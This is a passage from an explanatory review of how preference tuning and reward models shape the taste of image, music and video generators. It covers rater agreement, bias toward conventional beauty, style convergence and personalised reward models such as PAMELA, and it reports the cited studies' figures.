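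DanceFlux shows the largest effect. On about 64% of prompts, its picture from the rewritten caption fitted the request no better than the one from the original caption. This is a lenient test, because even a slight improvement counted as a success. DanceFlux succeeded significantly less often than Flux Dev, the model it is based on.

PickScore tuning had a milder effect. When the caption asked for the opposite of conventional beauty, the tuned model's pictures still shifted in that direction, but less than the base model's, and they scored higher on conventional beauty. The tuned model's success rate was not significantly lower (p = 0.57).

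Playground succeeded less often than Stable Diffusion XL, although its score fell slightly further. Guo and colleagues attribute the larger fall to the high quality of Playground's ordinary pictures, which leaves more room to drop. This pair provides weaker evidence about tuning than the others, because Playground's developers trained it from scratch on Stable Diffusion XL's design instead of tuning the finished model.

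#### Reward models that mark down the right picture

A generator can hardly learn to make unattractive pictures on request if its reward model penalises them. To test whether reward models do this, Guo and colleagues gave them the rewritten caption and both pictures. HPSv3 gave the higher score to the picture that fit the caption only 38.1% of the time. The figure was 85.1% for PickScore and 96.5% for BLIP-L, a general image-text matching model with no preference training.

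Accuracy overstates how well some of the models did. The F1 scores published for most of them imply that the picture from the rewritten caption was the right answer about nine times in ten, so a model that always chose it would have been more accurate than PickScore. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, avoids this problem. HPSv3 scored 0.385, PickScore 0.713 and BLIP-L 0.888, so the order stays the same and HPSv3 is still worse than chance.

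HPSv3 and BLIP-L come from different model families, so the gap between them can't be attributed to preference training alone. ImageReward is a better comparison because it is built on BLIP, and it chose the fitting picture 76.2% of the time. Su and colleagues' caption tests showed an effect in the same direction. PickScore's result suggests that the effect varies considerably between reward models.

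Guo and colleagues ran a more controlled test using emotion. They generated pictures of happy people, then edited them to look sad, angry or afraid while trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt specified the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher than the happy one 44% of the time for sadness, 32% for fear and 19% for anger. BLIP did so 95%, 79% and 96% of the time, respectively.

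The generators showed a similar bias. Each was given thirty neutral prompts, once for each of four emotions, and BLIP rated how clearly each face showed the requested emotion. Flux Dev scored 0.50 for happy faces and 0.51 for angry ones. DanceFlux, a further-tuned version, scored 0.61 and 0.27, so the tuning made happy faces clearer and angry ones less clear. Nano Banana, Google's closed generator, scored 0.60 for happy faces and 0.84 for angry ones. Thirty prompts per emotion is a small sample, but DanceFlux's drop on angry faces is large.

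#### Real photographs and paintings

Generated pictures tend to look polished even when they are meant to be ugly, so Guo and colleagues also used real photographs. They searched AVA, the photography-contest dataset, for deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure and similar effects, and kept 2,928 photographs after screening with a language model. For each photograph, another generator made a clean picture from a description that left out the effect. HPSv3 then scored both pictures against a prompt that asked for the effect.

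The clean pictures scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs that imitate worn or damaged film, and about 8 for intentional blur and for extreme exposure. Some of the gap may have other causes, since the two pictures in a pair differ in more than the requested effect, but those other differences don't as easily explain why the gap varies so much between effects.

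About 10,000 paintings from the LAPIS dataset averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, which would rank them tenth of twelve on its leaderboard of image sources, below most modern generators. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while highly rated AI pictures score 10 to 15. Poor captions don't explain the low scores. The BLIP score for how well the captions matched the paintings was 0.996, and it fell to 0.086 when Guo and colleagues shuffled the pairings. The exact rank means little, because the leaderboard's generators worked from different prompts. But the scores do show that tuning a generator to maximise HPSv3 rewards it for moving away from the look of many real paintings.

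### One team's taste

Nano Banana's score fell the most of the ten models, and its images kept almost all of the captions' content. A widely used commercial generator can therefore make attractive pictures by default and unattractive ones on request. This shows that the conflict is avoidable, but not which method avoids it, because Google hasn't published how it tuned the model.

Flux Krea did best in the Flux family. The company Krea built it with Black Forest Labs (BFL) to escape the "AI look", a glossy style with waxy skin, bright light and blurred backgrounds. BFL calls it an "opinionated" model in *FLUX.1 Krea*. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, Krea reasons that averaging people's preferences produces a compromise that pleases nobody. The company gives the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A model could learn either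 taste from that user's choices, but the merged choices don't favor either style strongly enough to satisfy either user.

Krea's argument doesn't apply to lettering, anatomy and prompt-following, which have right answers. For those, Krea favours large amounts of varied data. It also accepts narrowing a model towards one look, but objects to who chooses that look. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's approach, describes basic training as covering as many looks as possible, including bad ones that users may want to steer away from. Later tuning then collapses the model on purpose towards a chosen look.

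Flux Krea's result is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Krea started from a raw model that had not been through Flux Dev's tuning. Guo and colleagues suggest that this, or light tuning afterward, may explain the result just as well as the narrower taste does. A proper test would tune two copies of one generator by the same method, one on a single person's choices and the other on the same number of choices pooled from many people.

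The two copies might well be equally narrow. Tuning a model heavily to one person's taste can reduce variety as much as tuning it to a crowd's, and a user who dislikes Krea's taste gains nothing from its coherence. The advantage would come from having several opinionated models to choose from.

### Do different models converge?

In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues write that many image generators have converged on a narrow set of default looks. They give this convergence as the motivation for a new model but don't measure it.

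The most detailed recent measurements come from tests of language models that design web pages. In *Design Creativity Bench*, Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 160 briefs for screens such as dashboards and settings pages, which the models wrote in HTML. A scoring system compared layouts and colour schemes, ignoring superficial differences such as wording and icons, and gave each pair of pages a distinctiveness score from 0 (the same) to 1. The scores were fairly good at identifying the pairs that people called distinct, with an area under the curve of 0.85.

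For the same brief, pages by models from different companies were an average of 0.592 apart, while a model's page and a human designer's were an average of 0.764 apart. The models' pages were therefore closer to one another than to the human ones. Each brief had only one human design, so these averages don't establish that models are more alike than people are. Two designers given the same brief might also have produced similar pages.

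Rusia and colleagues also looked at variety within each model. The briefs came in pairs with the same purpose but a different industry and content, such as two dashboards for different businesses. A model's two pages averaged 0.581, against 0.902 for the human pages, with higher scores meaning more variety. The human score may be inflated, because different designers could have made the two pages. A fairer comparison is the models' own score of 0.811 on unrelated tasks, which shows that they can vary more than they did within a pair.

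GPT-6 Astra's pages were the most distinct from other companies' pages (0.646) but the most similar to each other across paired briefs (0.472). Across all 15 models, how much a model's pages differed from other companies' pages was essentially uncorrelated with how much they differed from each other. A company that gives its model a recognisable style may make the market more varied while giving each of its own users less variety.

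These findings don't apply directly to image generators. Code for a settings page has to follow conventions that a painting doesn't, and the models generally couldn't use outside images or design frameworks, while the human designers adapted existing designs from public libraries. Rusia and colleagues work for Kombai, which sells AI design tools. They also compared finished models with people rather than with untuned versions of the same models, so tuning is only one possible cause of the sameness. They note that most researchers blame tuning, but that recent work traces the sameness of language models' output to the basic training objective, which rewards likely outputs.

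Chatbots show a similar pattern in verbal tasks. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Individual chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers were much more alike than people's. Again, the comparison is with people, not with untuned models.

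However, there is some evidence that image generators differ from one another. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) presents a method that gives two generators the same prompts and uses a vision-language model to look for features that are more common in one set of pictures. These differences are often subtle and hard to spot in a large collection, so a casual viewer could overestimate how alike two generators are, though subtle differences may not be the ones that users want.

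Researchers could test whether shared taste makes different generators' images more alike by tuning several unrelated generators on the same reward model and comparing their images before and after. Chen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this, but all their versions started from the same generator.

### Do the people who use them converge?

A model can narrow its users' work even if it produces varied pictures, because many people may accept its first suggestion. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 19 studies comparing people who worked with generative AI to people who worked without it, and found that the work of those who used AI was more alike. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect size of d = 0.334, about a third of a standard deviation.

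The effect is small. If similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen AI-assisted score would exceed a randomly chosen unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. De Rooij and Biskjaer found no sign that publication bias explained the result. They argue that a slight effect could still matter when very many people use similar systems.

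The effect was strongest when people generated ideas for a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker for open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Some studies covered visual art, but Dolan notes that most of the evidence comes from text tools and that few studies covered music. A few studies compared published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and found a small loss of variety. A few others suggest that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI. Both findings rest on little data.

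This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the pooled studies compare using AI with not using it. An untuned model might make people's work just as similar. De Rooij and Biskjaer liken the effect to fixation, in which seeing an example limits the ideas people have afterwards. Any shared example can do that, whether or not it reflects average taste. A study of tuning would give some users the original generator and others the tuned one, then compare the variety of the pictures each group kept.

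### Training data, captions, guidance and short prompts

Tuning is one possible reason generated pictures look alike, and training data is another. Aesthetic filters exclude whole styles before tuning begins, as the audit of LAION's predictor found. Lee and colleagues at Krea add that such filters can discard photographs with intentional motion blur or softness. They also removed AI-generated images from the basic training data because they found that even a small proportion biased the model's output. If developers train on pictures from each other's generators, their models could converge without any preference tuning.

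But training data can't explain the differences between a generator and a tuned copy of it. It is also unlikely to explain DanceFlux's failures, since Flux Dev could make many of the unattractive pictures that DanceFlux didn't.

Captions also have an influence, because AI models write many of the captions used in training. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) tested how much of a caption writer's style reaches the picture. It used captions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o as prompts for image generators, then trained a classifier to identify the caption's writer from the picture alone. The classifier was right 49.85% of the time on pictures from FLUX.1-schnell, compared with 33% for guessing. Some of the writer's style therefore survives, though the generator seems to remove much of it. The experiment varied only the prompts given to already trained generators,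 so it can't show what happens when many developers use the same model to caption their training images.

Guidance is a setting that makes a generator follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the generator predicts the picture once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

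A higher w usually gives cleaner pictures that fit the prompt better, but less variety. In an idealised account, each picture's probability is proportional to how common it is without a prompt, multiplied by the w-th power of the prompt's likelihood given that picture. Suppose grey lighthouses are twice as common in the training data as orange ones, but half as likely to have the caption "a lighthouse at dusk". At w = 1, the generator produces the two equally often. At w = 3, it produces the orange one 80% of the time, even though no rater has expressed a preference.

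Guidance and preference tuning can also have overlapping effects. Lee and colleagues switched guidance off during the final stage of tuning and found that pictures made without it soon became much closer to those made with it. A tuned generator that still runs at its old guidance setting may therefore apply part of the same effect twice. Comparing a generator before and after tuning isolates the effect of tuning only if guidance stays the same, and the best comparisons would cover several guidance settings.

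Lee and colleagues trained Krea 2 mostly on long, detailed captions, but users tend to write short prompts, which leave more for the generator to decide. They therefore trained a language model to expand a user's prompt into a fuller description, partly by rewarding it for the quality of the resulting pictures. A prompt expander trained only on that reward can settle on a single safe style, so they added a second reward for visual differences between pictures made from the same prompt. Variety quickly collapsed when they reduced the weight of this second reward too far, and they had to keep it active throughout training. They give no figures, but this suggests that rewarding common taste can make pictures more alike even if only the prompts change.

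## What changes when the medium is music or video?

Listeners agree less about voices than viewers do about landscapes, but more than viewers do about artworks. Generated music and video also take longer to rate than images. A rater can compare two pictures in seconds but may need several minutes to hear two songs. Datasets for generated music therefore tend to have few judgements per item, and some of the largest come with no measure of agreement.

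### Agreement about voices

Bruder and colleagues used recordings of 22 classically trained Brazilian women. Each performed three melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and also spoke the words as if to adults and as if to an infant. Sixty-two listeners in Frankfurt rated how much they liked each of the 330 recordings on a scale from 1 to 9, then rated them all again within two weeks. In the last column below, a higher beholder index means more private taste.

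| Style | Average rating | Mean-minus-one agreement | First beholder index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to an infant | 3.8 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Lullaby | 5.2 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Opera | 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Pop | 5.4 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Speech to adults | 4.8 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

Some of the disagreement is noise. Each listener's ratings in the two sessions correlated at 0.49 on average. At that reliability, one session's ratings from a listener with perfectly typical taste would correlate with the group average at only about 0.70, the square root of 0.49. By the beholder index, which excludes this noise, private taste still outweighs shared taste in every style. The recordings were also fairly alike, since trained singers performed the same few tunes. Including untrained singers would probably have produced more agreement.

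Bruder and colleagues applied the idea that people agree more about natural things than about cultural ones to sound. They predicted that listeners would agree most about lullabies, less about pop and least about opera, and that they would agree equally about speech to infants and speech to adults. Both predictions failed. Listeners agreed as much about opera as about lullabies, and they agreed more about speech to infants than about speech to adults.

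Half the listeners said they liked opera, and they may have shared a standard for judging it. Agreement averaged 0.51 among opera fans and 0.39 among people who were neutral or didn't know the genre, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Agreement about infant-directed speech seems to come from shared dislike, since it received the lowest ratings and some listeners said they found the baby talk annoying.

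People who scored higher on a questionnaire about musical experience agreed more with the group about singing (correlations of 0.33 to 0.40), but not about speech. Either their tastes were more typical or they rated more consistently. Either way, a panel of musicians is likely to agree more about songs than the general public would.

### Culture and dissonant chords

The best-known evidence that musical taste differs between cultures concerns the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon with little exposure to Western music. *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception* (McDermott et al., 2016) compared their ratings of how pleasant various sounds were with ratings from residents of a Bolivian town, a Bolivian city and the United States.

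The Americans preferred consonant chords, whose notes Western listeners hear as blending, to dissonant ones, whose notes they hear as clashing. The Bolivian town and city residents had the same preference, but less strongly. The Tsimane' found both kinds of chord equally pleasant. They probably didn't misunderstand the task, because they could hear differences between sounds much as Western listeners do and reacted similarly to familiar sounds and to acoustic roughness.

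*Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations of musical intervals* (McPherson et al., 2020) tested when listeners mistake notes played together for a single sound. Amazonian and Western listeners both did so more often when the notes were consonant, but the Amazonians had no preference for consonance. People in different cultures can therefore hear a chord in much the same way without liking it equally. These results are group averages, so they don't show how much individuals within a group agree.

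Assumptions about harmony can also enter the tools that grade generated music. To test automatic measures, *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) shifts the pitch and timing of notes at random and treats the result as less musical, by a standard it calls Western. Random pitch changes often create dissonance, which Tsimane' listeners might not mind.

### Films rated from moment to moment

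A film can be beautiful in one scene and dull in the next. In *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content*, Ekinci, Buhlmann and Kaiser (2026) had people watch a film without sound and move a slider throughout to show how appealing it looked. Thirty-seven people watched *Home*, a nature documentary, and another 30 watched *Loving Vincent*, an animated film in the style of Van Gogh's paintings. The researchers measured twelve visual features, including colourfulness, symmetry and movement, and used them to predict the ratings second by second.

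Ekinci and colleagues predicted each viewer's ratings of a film with models fitted either to that viewer's ratings of other parts of the film or to the average ratings of everyone else. For the nature documentary *Home*, the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was about 2 standard deviations above zero with both methods. For *Loving Vincent*, which is animated with oil paintings, it was 1.58 standard deviations above zero with personal models but only 0.66 with models based on other viewers. This fits the finding that people agree less about art than about natural scenes, though the study used only one film of each kind and different viewers for each.

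The same visual feature could also have opposite effects in different films. Frames whose parts resembled one another and combined easily into a whole received higher ratings in *Home* but lower ones in the painted *Loving Vincent*. Ekinci and colleagues suggest that people may look at painted images more reflectively and enjoy complexity. Alternatively, the network that measured these features may suit photographs better than paintings because it learned from ordinary scenes.

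Leaving out the measure of movement didn't make predictions worse within either film. This is only weak evidence that movement doesn't matter to beauty, because the researchers reduced all the motion in each frame to a single number. The timing of ratings also adds noise. On average, viewers first moved the slider more than two seconds after a cut, so researchers have to shift the ratings back to line them up with the scene that prompted them.

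### Users' votes on generated music

In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) tuned Google's music generator MusicLM on its users' choices. A user typed a prompt, received two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to one. The developers gave no instructions about what to listen for, because they wanted the choices to reflect overall taste. They collected 300,000 comparisons and trained a reward model on most of them. It predicted 60% of the remaining choices.

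Members of the team also judged 156 of the pairs and matched the user's choice 60% of the time. If listeners split by the same ratio on every pair, that ratio would be about 72 to 28. Cideron and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of music, and contrast it with 73% to 77% for judgements of text summaries. Differences in taste are a likely cause, but the users had also written the prompts and knew what they wanted. The developers give the example of "upbeat workout music", which could mean a retro guitar solo or a technopop beat.

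Listeners preferred the clip with the higher automatic score for prompt-following only 51.6% of the time, and the clip with the higher score for sound quality only 53.3% of the time. Yet after the music model was tuned on the reward model, experienced listeners preferred its clips to the original model's 74% of the time, excluding ties. A reward model can mispredict many individual choices and still reflect what people like on average.

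*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a public site where visitors type a prompt, hear two tracks without knowing which generators made them, and vote. The site replaces identifying details with a code that stays the same between visits, so researchers can link one listener's votes and look for stable private taste, which few preference datasets allow. But the code does not indicate a listener's culture, and the developers expect users to be disproportionately American and enthusiastic about AI.

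Visitors write their own prompts, so two people seldom judge the same pair and the votes can't show how much listeners agree. For a rough estimate, two of the researchers behind the reward model TuneJury judged 30 of the pairs themselves (Kim, Lee and colleagues, *TuneJury*, 2026). One matched the recorded votes on 19 pairs and the other on 21, and they agreed with each other on 26. They may have had more similar tastes than the public does, but 30 pairs are too few to tell.

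TuneJury matched the vote on 72% of the site's 1,340 test pairs, slightly more than either researcher did on the small sample. An average usually predicts a stranger's choice better than one listener's taste does, so the higher score doesn't mean that TuneJury has better taste.

### Crowdworkers and repeated judgements

MusicPrefs, the dataset introduced in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, contains 2,520 pairs of clips. Each pair went to one crowdworker, who judged musicality and fidelity (sound quality) separately without seeing the prompt. Two more people judged 126 of the pairs. At least two of the three agreed on musicality for 88% of these pairs and on fidelity for 76%.

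The raters could choose either clip or a tie, so three people answering at random would produce a majority 78% of the time, or about 80% if they chose a tie as rarely as the crowdworkers did. These figures therefore show agreement only a little better than chance on musicality and no better than chance on fidelity. Sound quality should be easier to agree on than musical appeal, so this result suggests that carelessness or unclear questions caused much of the disagreement.

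*From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* (2025) found that learned aesthetic scores predicted the MusicPrefs votes very poorly. The scores may measure preference badly, but even a good measure would do poorly at predicting votes this inconsistent.

Agreement was higher in CMI-Pref, a collection of 4,027 pairs that 31 annotators labeled for *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026). When three annotators judged 500 of the pairs again, they matched the original label for musicality 75.2% of the time. The pairs came from 23 generators of varied quality, so some choices were probably easy. The annotators also recorded how confident they were and explained each choice, which could help separate close calls from strong preferences. The project kept no personal identifiers and little other information about the annotators.

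A survey can also have many raters but too few answers from each to measure individual taste. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025) asked 7,800 questions about which of two clips people preferred, but each participant answered only three. The resulting dataset, AIME, supplied most of TuneJury's training pairs.

### Panels of musicians

For *SongEval*, Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 16 musically trained raters score 2,399 complete songs in English and Chinese, with four raters per song. The raters scored coherence, memorability, the naturalness of the singer's breathing and phrasing, clarity of structure, and overall musicality. Yao and colleagues say the scores approximate a consensus of expert musicians and aren't meant to represent personal taste.

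The dataset has no published measure of agreement between its raters, so we don't know how strong their consensus was. A model trained on it reached a correlation of 0.92 with the musicality scores, but easy cases could have raised that figure. Some of the songs are incomplete, off-pitch or closer to speech than singing, and almost anyone would mark those down.

*SongBench* (Wu, Lei et al., 2026) selected its panel more strictly. It began with 29 candidates from professional music backgrounds and rejected those who failed to rank music generators in the expected order of quality. From the rest, it chose ten whose ratings correlated well with those of four "elite experts" and clearly separated the generators. At least three annotators then rated each song. *SongBench* reviewed or removed songs if their ratings were very uneven or a rater seemed to have given the same score throughout.

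Wu and colleagues first selected raters who agreed with the experts, then screened out some of the remaining disagreement. They describe the 11,717 songs left as reflecting a stable professional consensus, but they don't report how much the raters agreed before or after this filtering.

Their results also depend on how different the songs are. When one song came from LeVo and the other from Suno, their scoring model picked the experts' preferred song 86% of the time. When both came from the same generator, it was right 64% of the time for LeVo and 62% for Suno. TuneJury's results vary similarly, from 67% on AIME to 91% on pairs made from SongEval ratings. Kim, Lee and colleagues kept only SongEval pairs whose average ratings were at least half a point apart.

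Other projects have adopted SongEval's standard. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026) used SongEval's ratings as training data for competing systems and had experts with formal musical backgrounds rate the test songs. A system could do well in the challenge and still be poor at predicting what an untrained listener enjoys.

Streaming services hold large records of what individuals play, which could reveal much more about private taste. Ma, Xia and colleagues argue that these records are the wrong data for training a reward model, because they show which genres and playlists a person likes but not which of two generated clips is better made or fits the prompt. *PAG-Agent* (2026) instead uses evidence of a person's listening to write instructions for generating music that suits them. It treats population-level scores as useful for judging audio quality but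 not as direct evidence of individual preference.

### What time adds

Listening time makes judgements of music expensive. The songs in SongEval last 140 hours in total, so rating every song four times takes about 560 hours of listening. At the stated rate of $5 per song for each rater, this costs about $48,000. Collecting nine ratings per song, to match the minimum number of votes per pair in the image dataset HPDv3, would cost about $108,000.

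*MR-FlowDPO* (2025) reports that tuning a music generator on 32,000 pairs of clips judged by people gave no better results than tuning it on pairs that automatic scores had selected from the same clips. This gives developers a reason to use automatic scores instead of listeners, and a stronger one if the finding holds more widely. But without listeners, developers lose any record of who disagreed.

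Shorter clips take less time to judge but lose information. When Cideron and colleagues trained their reward model on only three to five seconds of each clip, its accuracy fell from 60% to about 56%, so some of what people responded to must develop over a longer period. Music Arena allows a vote after four seconds of each track, but it records when the listener played and paused each one, so researchers can exclude hurried votes.

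Even when people hear a whole song, a reward model may not capture how it changes. TuneJury averages a clip's features over time before scoring it, so a song with a dull verse and a thrilling chorus could get much the same score as one that is mildly pleasant throughout. One listener may love the first song for its chorus while another gives up during the verse, but the average reflects neither reaction.

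Liking also changes with repetition. *Back to the inverted-U for music preference* (Chmiel and Schubert, 2017) reviewed earlier experiments and found that most fit a pattern in which liking rises as music becomes familiar and falls when it becomes too familiar. Preference votes on newly generated clips mostly record first impressions, so they can't show whether a listener would want to hear the song again next week or whether two people would tire of it at the same rate.

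### Separating motion from looks in video

A generated video can look beautiful in every frame and still move badly, as when a walking person's feet slide over the ground. For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected about 182,000 comparisons with separate labels for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. Their reward model, VideoReward, scores each of the three. It computes the visual and motion scores before it processes the prompt, so following the prompt well can't raise them.

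*VideoScore2* (He et al., 2025) instead divides quality into visual quality, match to the prompt, and consistency with physics and common sense. People scored 27,168 videos on all three, and the model learned to write out its reasoning before giving its scores. A video in which a cup passes through a table should lose marks for consistency even if the lighting is lovely.

Separate scores help distinguish such defects from taste, as with six-fingered hands in pictures. But motion is also partly a matter of taste. One viewer may like a slow, drifting camera that another finds tedious, even when the movement is physically plausible. VideoReward is still a population-level model. Liu and colleagues also let users set the weight of each score during generation, which helps someone who cares more about motion than looks, but doesn't help when two people like different kinds of motion.

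### Does tuning make generated music more alike?

Experiments with the reward model TuneJury provide some indirect evidence that picking a favourite for each prompt needn't make a collection more uniform. Kim, Lee and colleagues first left the generators unchanged and used TuneJury to choose the best of up to 32 clips for each prompt. In the two generators they checked for loss of variety, the chosen clips became more varied as the number of candidates grew.

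They then tuned a small generator, FluxAudio-S, on the top-scoring tenth of its own clips. The reward rose, but the music moved further from a reference collection of human-made tracks, and the strongest tuning moved it furthest. When they repeated the process at the gentlest setting, the reward fell below its starting level by the third round. In a separate experiment, they adjusted the random noise from which each clip starts, without changing the generators' weights. This brought the music of a weak generator, TangoFlux, closer to the human collection but moved a stronger generator's music further away.

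TuneJury may be partly responsible for the drift because it undervalues real recordings. In one test set, people rated real music the most musical of five sources, but TuneJury ranked it third, behind two versions of the generator MusicGen. Most of its training pairs compare AI-generated clips with each other, so it could learn little about how real music compares. HPSv3 similarly gives real paintings low scores.

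A generator could move away from human music by developing an artificial sound and still produce many different pieces. In *MR-FlowDPO*, listeners preferred the tuned model's music in every genre that appeared often in the test set, so tuning didn't help one of these genres at the expense of the others. But that result concerns quality within each genre, and a generator could improve in all of them while its jazz pieces, for instance, became more alike.

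## Can a model learn one person's taste?

A model can learn part of a person's taste in pictures from a handful of ratings, choices or comments, but the measured benefit depends heavily on how researchers test it. In the best-controlled comparison, viewers chose pictures tuned to their own taste over pictures tuned to someone else's about 54% of the time. Studies that used more distinctive styles or an AI judge report much larger gains.

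### How PAMELA predicts a rating

PAMELA, by Maerten and colleagues, is both a dataset and a personalised reward model. The dataset holds about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated images. About 15 people rated each image, and the average rater scored 365 images. The images are split into 1,977 artistic ones, with prompts drawn from LAPIS, and 3,100 photographic ones, with subjects ranging from architecture to food. Raters gave each image a single score covering how beautiful it was, how much they liked it and how drawn they were to it.

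The predictor works with embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar things have similar lists. It combines several of them:

- embeddings of the image and its prompt, from an existing vision-language network
- an embedding of a short description of the image's content, style and emotion
- an embedding of a short description of the rater, such as age, gender, education and experience of art
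- a user embedding, which is different for every rater in the training data

Training adjusts each user embedding to improve the model's predictions of that rater's scores, so the embedding can capture personal taste that age or education doesn't explain. A small network turns all the embeddings into one predicted rating. Maerten and colleagues trained the model on their own data together with LAPIS and PARA, which has about 30,000 photographs with around 25 ratings each.

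A new user has no embedding, so the system builds one from 15 images that the person has rated. It first averages the embeddings of those images, giving more weight to the ones with higher ratings:

profile = sum of (rating × image embedding) / sum of ratings

It then finds the five training users with the most similar profiles and blends their user embeddings, with weights proportional to exp(similarity/0.1). A neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 therefore counts about 2.7 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.8. *Premier* (2026) also represents new users as combinations of known ones, while *PIPE*, by Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, combines a set of base user types.

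A weakness of PAMELA's profile is that it depends on which images the person happened to see as well as how they rated them. If someone gave all 15 images the same score, their profile would be the plain average of the images' embeddings. That average contains no information about their taste, but the system would still match them with five neighbours.

### How much does the personal part add?

The main test used 27 people who were not in the training data. Given two images that one of these people had rated, PAMELA picked the higher-rated image 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3.

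Even this two-point lead may overstate the value of personalisation. It comes from using fifteen images, the setting that scored best of several on the test data itself. Accuracy was about 65% with 20 or 25 images, though more images should help. With five, it was at most 64.1%, slightly below HPSv3. Unlike HPSv3, PAMELA had also trained on ratings that used the same slider and the same two image generators as the test data.

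Maerten and colleagues also trained versions of the model with one kind of input missing. Averaged over the three datasets, the version without user embeddings did better than the full model for new users (71.9% against 70.6%) and worse for known users (71.2% against 73.1%). Learning a person's own embedding therefore helps, but borrowing one from five neighbours seems to make the model slightly worse.

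These averages include many pairs that can be predicted from shared taste. Pairs on which two users prefer opposite images are a better test of personal taste. A population-level model is right about only one of the two users, so it scores 50%. PAMELA scored 61.4% for known users and 55.2% for new ones. The figure for new users is based on about 13,000 choices, but they come from a few dozen people at most, so it is less precise than that many independent choices would make it.

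Some of the remaining errors are probably noise. A person who likes two images equally will seldom give them exactly the same score on a continuous slider, and the test counts the tiny difference as a preference. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs with similar scores, accuracy rose to nearly 80%, and the lead over HPSv3 grew slightly.

### Do people prefer pictures tuned to them?

Predicting ratings is useful only if it leads to pictures that people like more. Maerten and colleagues tuned the prompt and left the generator, FLUX.2, unchanged. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, the generator made a picture from each, and PAMELA predicted how one user would rate the pictures. The process repeated from the prompt whose picture scored highest, for up to five rounds.

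Six people from the training data then compared pictures made from 18 prompts without knowing how each was made. Their 7,650 comparisons produced the following Elo scores. The last column shows each score as an expected win rate.

| Picture | Score | Expected wins against the untuned picture |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the viewer | 1065 | 57% |
| Tuned to another user | 1038 | 53% |
| Untuned | 1016 | 50% |
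| Tuned with HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Tuned with Q-Align, another population-level scorer | 922 | 37% |

Personalization accounts for the 27-point difference between the first two rows, which corresponds to winning about 54% of comparisons. Tuning to anyone in the group gained 22 points over the untuned picture, so nearly half of the total improvement was not personal.

Maerten and colleagues report that the 95% confidence intervals for 1065 and 1038 don't overlap the interval for the untuned picture. They don't say whether those two intervals overlap each other, but the intervals probably don't. Each viewer judged every possible pair, so the viewer's own picture, which scored 1065, and the untuned one should have appeared equally often and have intervals of similar width. The untuned picture's interval doesn't overlap the one around 1038 when the scores are 22 points apart, so a similar interval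 around 1065, which is 27 points away, shouldn't overlap it either.

That makes chance an unlikely explanation for these six viewers' gains, but with so few people, another six might gain more or less. All six had their own learned embeddings. The study didn't test how well the model works for a new user, who would have only a borrowed embedding.

The poor result for HPSv3 is also weaker evidence for personalisation than it looks. Tuning with HPSv3 produced a glossy, oversaturated style, consistent with what Guo and colleagues found about its scoring. A fairer test of personalisation would tune prompts with PAMELA after removing all information about the user.

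Some of the gain may have come from subject matter rather than style. One prompt described raw concrete walls with fiddle-leaf figs. The language model had instructions to keep the content the same, but its rewritten prompts moved the scene to a "mystical forest" for one user and to a city street for another. A viewer who likes forests might prefer the first picture regardless of its colours or composition.

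#### Age and saturated colour

Maerten and colleagues also tuned prompts for age groups, by averaging the embeddings of everyone in a group. Pictures for younger users had more saturated colours. They conclude that reward models score strong colour highly because certain groups dominate the training data, rather than because everyone likes it.

This is plausible, since HPDv3's raters were mostly young adults. But the evidence comes from pictures that the predictor favoured. A direct test would be to show younger and older people the same picture at several levels of saturation and compare their ratings.

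### Choices, comments and weights

PAMELA uses ratings from a new user. PIGReward, from *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025), uses past choices between images, as does PPD, from *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2025). *ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) uses written comments. The systems differ in how much they rely on simulated users, which are artificial profiles that stand in for people.

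| System | What a new user provides | Use of simulated users | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAMELA | 15 rated images | None | Ratings by 27 new users; comparisons by 6 known ones |
| PIGReward | 5 to 15 ranked sets of images | None in its own benchmark | Predicting the rankings of 75 people |
| PPD | 4 choices between two images | 3, in a first experiment | GPT-4o judging on behalf of 469 real users |
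| ViPer | Comments on 8 to 20 images | 5,000, for training | 20 people ranking images |

#### Written reasons for past choices

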